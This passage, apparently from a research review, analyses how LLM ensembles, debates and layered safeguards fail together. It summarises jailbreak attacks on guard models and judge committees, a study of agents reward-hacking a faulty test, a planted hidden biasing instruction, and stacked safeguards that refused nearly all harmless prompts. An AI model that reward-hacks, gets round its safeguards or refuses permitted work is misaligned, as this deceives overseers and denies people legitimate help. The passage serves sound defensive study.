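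Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Changing the coding tool or the programming language often made no difference. In 87 of the 158 pairs of flawed programs from different coding tools, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

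Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible panels of three programs, and the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a panel. Of these panels, 11,844 (68%) never failed.

One program failed 10,469 times, and without it the mean for single programs would be only 173, so most of the improvement comes from outvoting that one program. Also, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so any panel with at least two of them is perfect, which accounts for 10,296 of the 11,844 perfect panels. In the other 7,000 panels, at least two of the three programs were flawed, and voting removed every failure in 1,548 of them. These 1,548 panels are the clearest evidence in the experiment that flawed programs can correct one another, but they make up fewer than a quarter of the 7,000.

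*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Pato Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote the programs, and a program or panel counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a panel of five, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was only 24%. Changing the prompt had almost no effect.

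No combination in that study beat the strongest model. GPT-oss-120B had a reliability of 0.98 on its own, and panels that combined it with its best partner, GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. Different failures could also have the same cause. On one problem, 34 flawed programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged.

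### Picking the best member in advance

Studies that compare a vote with its best member usually identify that member after marking the answers. A designer has to choose beforehand, which is harder, and choosing afterwards also tends to overstate the best member's accuracy. Suppose 15 models each have a true accuracy of 75% and answer 305 questions independently. The luckiest will typically score about 79%, and a vote would have to beat that score, though the same model would probably score about 75% on new questions. Correlated errors make this effect smaller, because easy or hard questions then raise or lower all the scores together.

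The Colombian result wasn't luck, because Gemini's lead over every other model was statistically significant and the ranking of the models was largely the same across the ten areas of law. A designer with a few hundred marked questions could have identified Gemini as the most accurate model and would have been right to use it alone.

Testing models is a more reliable way to find the best one than going by size or reputation. The full-size GPT-4.1 did worse than its mini version on both GPQA (48% against 52%) and AIME (17% against 24%). The best model can also depend on the questions. In the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, Qwen 3.7 Plus had or shared the highest score on three of the four medical tests, but GPT-5.6 Luna beat it on the fourth.

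When failures are rare, an ordinary test may not identify the best member. The worst program in the experiment by Ron and colleagues failed on about 1% of inputs but passed all 200 entry tests. A program with that failure rate would pass them about 12% of the time, and one that fails on 419 inputs in a million would pass about 92% of the time. Someone who had only those 200 tests couldn't have told the 27 perfect programs from the 21 flawed ones. A program chosen at random had a 56% chance of being perfect, compared with 68% for a random panel of three. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs in a million, and the worst panel failed on 419.

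## How can a vote strengthen the biases of the dominant models?

When most voters share a bias, a vote can strengthen it. Suppose five language models check forum posts for abuse, and each is slightly too likely to flag harmless posts in a regional dialect. The panel can flag such posts more often than any of its members, even if the models never communicate. The problem gets worse if several of the models come from one family, and can get worse still if they see one another's verdicts.

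### How a mild leaning becomes a near-certain result

If each of five models independently flags a harmless dialect post 60% of the time, a majority of them will flag it 68% of the time. With 25 models the figure is 85%, and with 101 it is 98%. We call this effect sharpening because the panel's verdicts are more uniform than those of its members. Condorcet's theorem uses the same arithmetic, which applies to any answer that voters favour, right or wrong.

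The models don't need to communicate for a vote to sharpen their shared leaning. Their verdicts can be independent, with each model having the same 60% chance of flagging a post. Correlation between the verdicts would weaken the effect. If the five always gave the same verdict, the panel would flag 60% of the posts, just as one model does. Independence therefore helps a panel sharpen a shared leaning as well as cancel random errors.

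When a leaning is close to one half, a vote among five models multiplies its distance from one half by about 1.9, and a vote among 25 multiplies it by about 4. The factor is roughly 0.8√*N* for *N* voters, so making the panel four times as large doubles it.

A vote reduces a bias that each voter expresses less than half the time. If each model flags a harmless post 40% of the time, a panel of five flags it 32% of the time and a panel of 25 only 15%. Voting can therefore widen or narrow a gap between two groups of users, depending on how often each model flags each group's posts. In both rows below, each model flags harmless posts from group A 20 percentage points more often than those from group B.

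| Flagged by each model, A and B | Gap with one model | Gap with five | Gap with 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 37 points | 69 points |
| 30% and 10% | 20 points | 15 points | 2 points |

The effect of a vote also depends on which way each voter leans. If three models flag dialect posts 60% of the time and the other two flag them 40% of the time, the panel of five flags 54% of them, because the leanings mostly cancel. The vote sharpens a bias strongly when most voters lean the same way, which is more likely when they come from the same few model families.

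The effect can also build up over generations of models. Suppose a developer trains new models on a panel's majority answers, and the new models give those answers in the same proportions. If five models each choose one option 60% of the time, their majority chooses it 68% of the time. The majority of five new models trained on those answers chooses it 81% of the time, and the next panel's majority chooses it 95% of the time. Real training wouldn't copy the proportions exactly, but the vote itself would do nothing to reduce the bias.

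### Three models that nearly always said "Buy"

The three share-trading models in Zhang's study, whose votes were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones, already favoured Buy calls so strongly that voting could do little to strengthen the bias. From February to November 2026, a trading system asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily calls on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology. On 189 occasions, all three made a Buy or Sell call on the same stock on the same day. These joint calls were unanimous Buys 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall in the market.

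A prediction counted as right if the price moved in the predicted direction over roughly the next month of trading. The majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, almost the same as the average model (60.1%). A majority vote among three independent voters, each as accurate as the average model, would have been right 64.9% of the time.

The error correlation of 0.96 is weaker evidence about how the models reason than it seems, because when all three say Buy, the price alone determines whether they are all right or all wrong. Three analysts who said Buy every day would have an error correlation of 1 even if they had never read the same report. Their majority vote would still be no more accurate than a single analyst's, regardless of why they agreed.

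Zhang uses a simple model to show what happens to a unanimous verdict as a shared bias grows. Model *j* says Buy if

*z* + *b* + *e*ⱼ > 0,

where *z* is information that all three have, *b* is their common leaning towards Buy, and *e*ⱼ is noise particular to that model. As *b* grows, a unanimous Buy becomes almost certain, and its accuracy approaches the share of the time that prices rise anyway. The actual models hadn't reached that point. In calm markets, prices rose 53.2% of the time and unanimous Buys were right 61.9% of the time. After a fall, the figures were 61.9% and 69.0%. These gaps don't adjust for how strongly the chosen stocks move with the market, so they may overstate the models' skill.

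The 97.0% also covers only cases where all three models made a call. Sell made up 27.5% of all DeepSeek's calls, compared with 8.5% of Gemini's and 1.8% of Claude's. Most of DeepSeek's Sells must have come when at least one of the others made no call on that stock, so the unanimity figure understates how much the three disagreed.

DeepSeek's dissent wasn't clearly more accurate either. One trading policy in the study was to sell a stock whenever DeepSeek's answer was Sell. Prices then fell 58.5% of the time, compared with 51.4% for stocks picked at random on the same dates, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.16).

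The study covers one market and one sell-off, and a single author built the system, chose the stocks and added more during the study. Only 177 of the joint calls had a known outcome, and many of their one-month windows overlap, so the number of separate tests is even smaller. The study is good evidence that these three models leaned the same way on these stocks in 2026, but it can't show how often models agree on other financial questions.

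### One family in several seats

A family of models can also decide a vote by casting most of the votes. Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question. Three are near-copies built on the same base model. They always give the same answer, and it is right 70% of the time. The other two are independent of them and of each other, and each is right 80% of the time.

The three near-copies are always a majority, so the panel is right 70% of the time, ten points less often than either of the models it outvotes. On 19.2% of questions (0.3 × 0.8²), both of the better models are right and lose. If each family had one vote, the panel would be right

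0.8² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.864,

or 86.4% of the time. The copies needn't be exact for this to happen. If the three answered independently on one question in ten and identically on the rest, the panel of five would still reach only 71.9%.

The panel's answer will have any bias that the copies share. If all three always vote the wrong way on a topic, replacing the other two models with perfect ones wouldn't change any result there.

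Weighting votes by accuracy sometimes solves this. For independent voters, the best weight for a voter with accuracy *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0.85 at 70% accuracy and 1.39 at 80%. The three copies have a combined weight of 2.54 and the two better models 2.77. The better models therefore win whenever they agree, and accuracy returns to 86.4%. But adding a fourth copy raises the copies' combined weight to 3.39, and accuracy falls back to 70%.

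The same weights can lower a panel's accuracy when the copies are the more accurate models. Take two copies right 80% of the time and three independent models each right 70% of the time. A plain majority is right 84.7% of the time, because the three can outvote the copies when they all agree. With accuracy weights, the two copies together outweigh the other three and decide every question, so accuracy drops to 80%. The formula gives each copy full weight for its accuracy, even though the second copy adds no information.

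A designer without marked answers may try to estimate each model's accuracy from how often it agrees with the rest, which is worse. In the panel with three copies, each copy agrees with the other four members 81% of the time on average, while each of the two better models agrees with the others only 63.5% of the time. A system that treated agreement as accuracy would give the most weight to the copies, which are the least accurate members.

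A model that chooses between the voters' answers can add its own bias, since judges tend to prefer models whose mistakes resemble theirs, as described earlier. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a "meta-judge", a model that picks the best of several judges' verdicts. The study added a judge that was free of one common bias, because its verdict could not depend on the order in which it read the two answers being compared. The meta-judge showed no preference for this judge's verdicts, and an unbiased judge helps little if the model selecting the verdict can't recognise it.

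### When agents see one another's answers

In many systems the agents discuss a question before they vote. Discussion can correct an error if one agent points it out and the others agree. It can also turn a small initial leaning into a consensus. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) describes this effect with an equation that physicists use for magnets.

Let *m* be the group's average choice between two options, which is −1 if everyone picks the first and +1 if everyone picks the second. In each round, every agent sees the others' latest choices and chooses again, so that on average

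*m* in the next round = tanh[(λ*z* *m* + *h*) / *T*].

Here *h* is each agent's own leaning, λ is how strongly it follows the others, *z* is how many of them it sees, and *T* is the sampling temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. If λ*z*/*T* is below about 1, the group stays fairly close to its members' own leaning. Above that, agreement among the agents leads to more agreement.

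Suppose the agents' own leaning splits them 52.5% to 47.5% in the first round. If λ*z*/*T* is 0.5, the split settles at about 55–45. If it is 2, the split grows to 57–43 in the second round, 67–33 in the third and 81–19 in the fourth, and reaches 98–2 by the seventh. These figures are for a very large group. In a group of three to ten agents, the change from one outcome to the other as λ*z*/*T* rises is more gradual, and chance matters more.

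Okawa tested this on choices with no correct answer. In one task, agents picked one of two neutral symbols, and in another they decided whether Jane or John should do a set of jobs. At low temperatures, groups turned weak leanings into nearly unanimous choices within a few rounds, much as the equation predicts.

Similar patterns appeared in more realistic tasks. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built share portfolios together. Six identical judges, all running on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, compared answers written by those two models. At a temperature of 0.1, the groups settled on a biased consensus within one or two rounds. The portfolios concentrated on US shares, and the judges favoured answers from their own model. The judges also agreed less with human verdicts than they did at higher temperatures.

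Two differences in setup may explain the apparent conflict with the finding by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues that raising the temperature rarely changes the majority answer. Their samples never saw one another. In a debate, a few random choices in the first round change what every agent reads in the second, so the same amount of randomness can matter more. Okawa also tested temperatures from 0 to 1.5, a wider range than the 0.7 to 1.0 in their comparison.

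Mixing model families weakened the consensus but did not remove it. With three agents of the same model, the final average choice ranged from −0.7 to 0.5, depending on the leaning that Okawa had added. With one agent each from GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek, it ranged from −0.5 to 0.2. Of the models tested, DeepSeek followed others most readily and the GPT models least.

### Does debate make judges more biased?

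Ma and colleagues studied debates between two models about which of two answers is better. A judge gives its verdict, a critic objects, and the judge can then change its verdict. To measure bias, they changed something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, and recorded how often the verdict stayed the same. They tested three other biases similarly, by lengthening one answer, telling the models that most people preferred one answer, or asking the models to reason about the task first.

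On all four tests, consistency fell sharply after the first round and mostly stayed low. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places. The "order-blind" critic is an older Qwen model modified so that the order of the answers has no effect.

| Judge | Critic | Before debate | After one round | After three rounds |
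|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 79.3 | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | order-blind | 79.3 | 81.7 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4 | 77.3 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | order-blind | 81.4 | 80.2 | 82.1 |

Part of the fall may reflect instability rather than bias, because the measure counts every changed verdict, including changes unrelated to the order of the answers. The prompt also encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge. Running each debate twice on identical inputs would show how often verdicts change anyway. Whatever the cause, a debate that makes verdicts easier to flip is a poor safeguard.

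Discussion can also help. With the order-blind critic, GPT-4o-mini became more consistent than it had been alone, and its consistency improved with each round. A critic can't point out a weakness it shares with the judge, but the order-blind critic doesn't have this weakness, so it gives the judge a consistent view to compare with its own.

Meta-judges, which read several independent verdicts without a debate, also did better. Their overall consistency was typically within two percentage points of a single judge's. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own verdict after reading those of all four models, its consistency under a change of order rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on a second data set.

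### Stereotypes in group discussion

Social stereotypes are a common subject for these experiments, because a test can include questions whose only correct answer is that there isn't enough information to name a group. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, had four agents discuss such questions. In some teams, the agents spoke for the social groups in the question. They had instructions to cooperate, debate or compete.

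The highest figures come from specific conditions. Stereotyped answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, more than tripled when the discussion was competitive, and stereotypes spread to over 80% of agents in some settings.

Groups faced a harder test than single agents, because a group passed only if all four of its agents avoided the stereotype at the end. On BBQ, one of the three sets of questions, a single GPT-4.1-mini agent that spoke for one of the groups avoided stereotypes 86.4% of the time. With cooperation, all four agents did so 84.3% of the time. The average member of the group therefore avoided stereotypes at least 84.3% of the time, so cooperation lowered the agents' rate by at most 2.1 points and may have raised it.

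With competition, all four agents avoided stereotypes only 26.7% of the time. Competition must have made the agents themselves more biased, because the stricter test can't explain a rate this low. If each agent had still failed 13.6% of the time, at least 45.6% of discussions would have been free of stereotypes, even if no two agents ever failed on the same question (100 − 4 × 13.6).

Agents without a social identity did better. On BBQ, four cooperating GPT-4.1-mini agents all avoided stereotypes 93.1% of the time, as often as one agent alone, and on a second set the group did slightly better (88.7% against 88.1%). So communication by itself didn't always increase bias, and instructions to defend a group's interests caused much of the increase.

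Discussions can also end in stereotypes more often when each agent reads more messages. In groups of five cooperating GPT-4o-mini agents, 81.8% of discussions ended without stereotypes when every agent could read all the others' messages, compared with 86.9% when each agent could read only those of its neighbours in a chain.

### Reading earlier agents' reasons

In many systems, agents work in sequence, and each reads what the earlier ones wrote. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, gave such systems 70 decisions, such as who should receive an organ transplant. Each decision had three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. Each agent divided its preference among the candidates as percentages and gave a reason. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all three candidates get equal shares, 0.27 for a 60–20–20 split and 0.40 for a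 70–20–10 split.

The shares grew more unequal as the reasons passed from agent to agent. Giving the agents different professions or tasks, such as doctor, lawyer or analyst, didn't stop this, though an agent told to review the others' reasoning sometimes reduced the inequality for one step. In systems where agents read several predecessors, inequality rose to 2.04 times the first agent's level with GPT-4o-mini, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.44 times with a mixture of the two.

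A single outside sentence could start the process. When the input for a visa decision included a remark that young people often produce innovations, the first agent strongly favoured the youngest applicant and cited the remark. Later agents took its reasoning as confirmation and favoured that applicant even more strongly.

The test makes bias hard to avoid, because its prompts instruct the agents to give a preference between people and to consider age, race and gender. A rising Gini coefficient shows that the agents became more decided, but not whom they favoured. A separate check found that a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents tended to favour younger people, women and Black people across the 70 decisions. Most of the models were from 2024 and early 2025, so the sizes of these effects may differ in current models.

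Newer agents still copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a November 2026 study of agent teams, agents wrote code that had to pass tests. One test was faulty, and the rules forbade writing code just to satisfy it. Of agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. But influence doesn't fully explain why teams differ from single agents, because cheating rose from 7% among single agents to 33% in the first round of team play, before any agent could see a teammate's work. The experiments traced this rise to the teams' instructions, which included a promise to accept any code that passed the tests the agents could see, so instructions that every agent reads can create a shared bias before the agents exchange any messages.

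### A planted preference and an outside predictor

The strength of a group's bias also depends on which agents have it. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict which of 395 students would pass a mathematics course, and gave some of the agents a hidden instruction to favour female students in borderline cases. They measured bias by adding the fall in the predicted failure rate for female students to the rise in the rate for male students, both compared with the same system without the instruction.

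In the most complex system, one agent explained the patterns in the data and a second made a prediction. A conventional statistical model, which couldn't read the hidden instruction, made its own prediction. If the two predictions agreed, the system used the statistical model's estimate; otherwise, a third agent decided.

With Gemini 3, the instruction shifted outcomes by 10.3 points when only the explaining agent had it, 7.7 when only the predicting agent did and 0.8 when only the deciding agent did. Giving it to all three shifted outcomes by 36.6 points, almost twice the 18.8-point sum of the separate effects. A biased predicting agent creates more disagreements with the statistical model, and a biased deciding agent then settles them in the same direction. Either agent alone has less effect, because an unbiased deciding agent can reject biased predictions, and an unbiased predicting agent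 leaves few cases for a biased deciding agent to settle.

Wu and colleagues present this as a general finding, but their results are mixed. With Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, the joint shift was smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. In the simpler system without the statistical model, even Gemini's joint shift was 49.7 points, well below the sum of 70.4.

When only the predicting agent was biased, it shifted outcomes by an average of 20.5 points across five language models in the simpler system and 5.4 points in the system with the statistical model, a reduction of 74%. When every agent had the instruction, the reduction was only about 30%, from 22.5 points to 15.7. An independent source of predictions therefore helps, but it helps less if a biased agent decides when to use it.

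### Questions without a right answer

Whether sharpening is harmful depends on the question. If each model recognises a fraudulent email 60% of the time, a panel that recognises it 85% of the time is an improvement. If the models lean towards the wrong verdict, the vote adds errors, but someone could find them by checking. Questions of taste, values or custom have no correct answer to check against, and a vote can make one view far more common in the models' answers than it is among people.

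Suppose 60% of people think adult children should house their ageing parents, and 40% think they needn't. A language model that reflected this division would give the second view to 400 of every 1,000 people who asked. A panel of 25 such models, answering by majority vote, would give it to about 150, and a panel of 101 would give it to about 20. The vote would remove most of the minority's share even though every model represented the population accurately.

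Adding one model with a different outlook recovers little of this. Suppose four models each give the answer common in one culture 80% of the time, and a fifth, from another culture, gives the opposite answer 80% of the time. The fifth model's vote matters only when the other four are tied, which happens 15.4% of the time. The panel gives the first culture's answer 85% of the time, more often than any of the four would alone.

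Real models don't reproduce people's views in their true proportions, even before a vote. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that models tend to reflect the dominant views in their training data, often those of Western, educated and wealthy populations. They attribute this partly to the data and partly to the training, which rewards likely continuations of a text over unusual ones. Further training on human preferences can narrow the range of expression again. A majority vote then favours the most common answers in a distribution that already under-represents some groups.

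One response is to instruct agents to speak for different groups, which can produce a wider range of views than one model gives by default. In the studies that Sourati and colleagues review, however, these agents often reproduced only a group's average opinion, or an outsider's stereotype of the group, and missed the disagreements within it. Five personas played by one model may differ less from one another than five people from the same town.

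The effect may also reach the people who read the answers. Sourati and colleagues describe a cycle in which people adopt the models' phrasing and framing, and their writing later becomes training data. Evidence supports parts of this cycle, such as a decline in the variety of style on Reddit and in scientific writing. It is less certain how much the cycle changes what people believe.

Many practical decisions involve both facts and values. Whether a post contains a certain insult is a matter of fact, but whether the insult is serious enough to remove the post depends partly on the community's norms. If the panel returns only "remove", nobody can tell whether the two dissenting models misread the post or applied a different standard.

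## Do defences that are combined also fail together?

Most of the shared errors described so far arise without anyone trying to cause them. Nobody picks the questions on an ordinary benchmark to fool a particular panel, so the rate at which two models fail together should be similar on new questions of the same kind. But an attacker who wants a false invoice paid can keep rewriting the email, and gains most by finding a weakness that all the safeguards share.

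A safeguard here is any check that can block an input, an answer or an action, such as a filter or a guard model (a model trained to recognise harmful text). Designers usually combine safeguards by giving each one a veto, so an attack succeeds only if all of them miss it. Engineers call this defence in depth.

### When every safeguard has to miss

Suppose two safeguards see the same input and miss attacks with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. The earlier formula for two models that both accept a false claim extends to this case. If *r* is the correlation between the safeguards' misses, both miss with probability

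*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, both miss 1% of attacks. If *r* is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The second safeguard then misses 55% of the attacks that get past the first, instead of 10%.

The difference between independent and correlated failures grows as safeguards are added. Dung and Mai (2025) calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated.

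A majority vote among three safeguards fails more easily than a veto, which lets any one safeguard block an attack, because the vote fails when only two safeguards miss. If each safeguard independently misses 10% of attacks, the majority misses 2.8% and the veto misses 0.1%. If the individual miss rates stay at 10% but every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the majority misses between 5.5% and 14.5%, depending on how often all three miss the same attack. The vote can therefore miss more attacks than a single safeguard, which a veto can't do as long as the safeguards don't interfere with one another.

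Chenglin Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a case very close to the two-safeguard example. The safeguards checked actions that an agent proposed, such as deleting a database, and 560 of the actions were dangerous enough to block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent, so their misses had a correlation of about 0.43. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of the judges jointly missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

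Yang converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent safeguards that would produce it:

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates).

The constructed pair with a correlation of 0.5 is worth 1.26 safeguards on this scale. Pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4, and the rules plus one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. A DeepSeek judge paired with judges from OpenAI and Anthropic was worth 1.3, about the same as two Anthropic judges.

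A less accurate safeguard can be the better addition if its misses overlap less with those of the first. In the constructed example, adding a safeguard that misses 30% of attacks independently of the first lets 3% of attacks through, compared with 5.5% for one that misses 10% but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's. In Yang's tests, extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, but it caught two or three that each trio of judges had missed.

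Yang detected no correlation between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, but they missed too few of the same cases to establish independence. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection about cloud and infrastructure systems, which they weren't written for. On risky scripts collected by another team, where every safeguard missed most cases, the misses of paired rules and judges were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. Nobody in these tests was trying to get past the rules, but an attacker who knows them can write an action that none of them matches.

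### What an attacker changes

If two safeguards together miss 1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 20 random attempts has an 18% chance of getting at least one through. If they miss 5.5%, the chance is 68%. An attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer attempts, and can reuse whatever works.

Attackers can also develop attacks on a model of their own. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models and found that attacks transfer more readily between models with similar internal representations.

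In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, using 100 harmful requests and attacks that adapted to the safeguards. They first ran an automated attack that searched separately for a way past each safeguard, and repeated every search three times. They then tried a second kind of attack with about a thirtieth of the search effort. The table gives the percentage of attempts on Vicuna that produced a harmful answer.

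| Safeguard | How it works | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74 | 22 |
| Refusal prompt | instructions that encourage the model to refuse | 75 | 7 |
| Early probe | a classifier that reads the model's early internal activity | 75 | 21 |
| Anomaly check | blocks unusual-looking text without using a model | 74 | 24 |
| Middle probe | a classifier that reads activity halfway through the model | 73 | 21 |
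| Likelihood filter | blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72 | 24 |
| Perturbation vote | a vote over altered copies of the prompt, as in SmoothLLM | 65 | 19 |
| Guard model | a separate model that classifies prompts and answers | 3 | 19 |

Five of the seven defences made no measurable difference to the first attack. The guard model stopped nearly all of it but let through 19% of the second attack, even though that attack used a much smaller search. A designer who had tested against only the first attack would have overestimated the guard model.

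### Three ways to measure joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "failing together" can mean three different things, each of which needs its own experiment.

| Quantity | What the attacker does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerable requests | attacks each safeguard separately | Do the same harmful requests get past each one? |
| Misses on the same input | sends one prompt to every safeguard | Do the safeguards miss the same prompt? |
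| Success against the assembly | attacks all the safeguards at once | What gets past the whole system? |

Among the shared vulnerable requests, the safeguards other than the guard model tended to fail on the same ones, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.488 to 0.646. But two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model also tend to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.620. Five pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026. The experiment could not resolve differences that small, because the three estimates behind the baseline differed by up to 0.094.

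Much of the correlation arises because some requests are easier than others to get past any defence. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. By a second method, the difficulty of the requests accounted for 83% of the correlation.

This doesn't make the safeguards independent, and joint failures on easy requests do as much harm as any others. But it does affect the remedy, because if the model readily gives a harmful answer, training it to refuse may help more than replacing one weak filter with another.

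These correlations shouldn't be used in the formula for joint misses, which requires misses on the same input, because each safeguard faced prompts tailored to it. The guard model might still catch a prompt that gets past the likelihood filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore tested every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts, so both always passed on the unprotected model's answer. The anomaly check blocked 7 prompts, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786.

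A correlation of 1 can therefore mean either that two safeguards share a weakness or that neither has any effect on this attack. Comparing each safeguard with the unprotected model on the same prompts distinguishes the two cases. The likelihood filter did stop every prompt from an older kind of attack that adds a string of odd-looking characters.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards together, without the guard model. The attack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. Multiplying the attack success rates for each safeguard, as if the safeguards were independent, gives 14%. In separate attacks, 47% of requests had got past all six. With the guard model included, success fell to 2.3%, too close to the 3.0% against the guard model alone to tell whether the other six added anything.

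Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the attack may explain part of it. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on about 74% of requests. With a correlation of 0.62, the formula implies that both succeed on only 67%, even though no safeguard blocked either run. Requiring success in six separate runs lowers the figure further. In the same study, the overlap between separate attacks predicted success rates of 59% to 67% for four pairs of safeguards, while attacks on the assembled pairs succeeded 66% to 76% of the time. No pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

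Both target models are small and date from 2023. The tests covered only single prompts that ask for harmful content, not prompt injection, which is the threat in the invoice example. Joint failure is also hard to measure in a model that resists attack. Without a defence, Llama 2 gave a harmful answer in only about 15% of attempts, and the baseline correlation varied from 0.17 to 0.50 between pairs of runs, too unstable for a comparison. Current models that resist nearly all such attacks would be even harder to study this way, and the exact correlations may not apply to them.

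### A mixed committee under attack

Other evidence suggests that a varied committee is much harder to manipulate than a single model. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, attacked models that grade text. An attack counted as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. Maloyan's 2026 thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives these success rates for the strongest attack:

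| Judge or committee | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone, the most vulnerable judge | 73.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone, the most robust judge | 42.9% |
| Mixed committee of three | 39.4% |
| Mixed committee of five | 26.8% |
| Mixed committee of seven | 19.3% |

The thesis compares the committees with Gemma, which makes the improvement look as large as possible. Compared with Claude 3 Opus, the best single judge, the committee of three gained only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error, but the committee of seven cut successful attacks by more than half.

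The thesis suggests that models with different architectures make less correlated errors, so a majority can outvote the manipulated members. It calls this mechanism "a hypothesis consistent with the data", and neither work reports a correlation between the judges' errors. Maloyan and Namiot did report that mixed committees resisted attacks significantly better than committees with a single architecture. This observation, which the thesis describes as preliminary, supports mixing architectures but does not show why it helps.

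Less correlated errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The strongest attack manipulated three of the five judges tested alone more than half the time. If those five formed the committee and the attack manipulated each independently at the same rate as before, it would manipulate a majority 66% of the time. The measured rate was 26.8%. Either the attack affected the members less than when it targeted each alone, or the committee's way of combining scores must have reduced its effect.

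The experiments give some evidence that the attack affected other members less. When Maloyan and Namiot took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on another, the strongest kind worked 58% of the time between open models, 35% from open to proprietary models, and 32% between the two proprietary models. An attack made for one judge would therefore often fail to change enough of the other judges' votes.

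That protection could weaken against an attacker who can test prompts on the whole committee and keep those that sway a majority of the models. Maloyan and Namiot leave it to future work to study attacks that evolve in response to defences. Newer models have since replaced two of the judges, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes committees as the strongest mitigation identified in this work, but it cites the same experiment. Even without an attacker, the nine judges Kohli tested were worth only about 2.2 independent votes, and no way of weighting them clearly beat the best single judge.

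### What combining safeguards costs

Letting any one safeguard veto a message stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. If two safeguards each wrongly block 10% of harmless messages, together they block 19% when their mistakes are independent and 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5. Correlation therefore reduces wrongful blocks, but it also makes both safeguards more likely to miss the same attack. A majority vote of three independent safeguards with the same error rate would block only 2.8% of harmless messages, which is the main reason to accept a vote's weaker protection.

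In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, combining safeguards made Vicuna refuse most harmless prompts. Unprotected, the model refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts, and with a single safeguard it refused between 8% and 39%. For 60% of the prompts, at least one of the seven safeguards led to a refusal when tested alone. The combined system refused 83%, including 23 prompts that the model had not refused under any single safeguard. Some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, and in combination they produced new refusals. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the full system refused 398.

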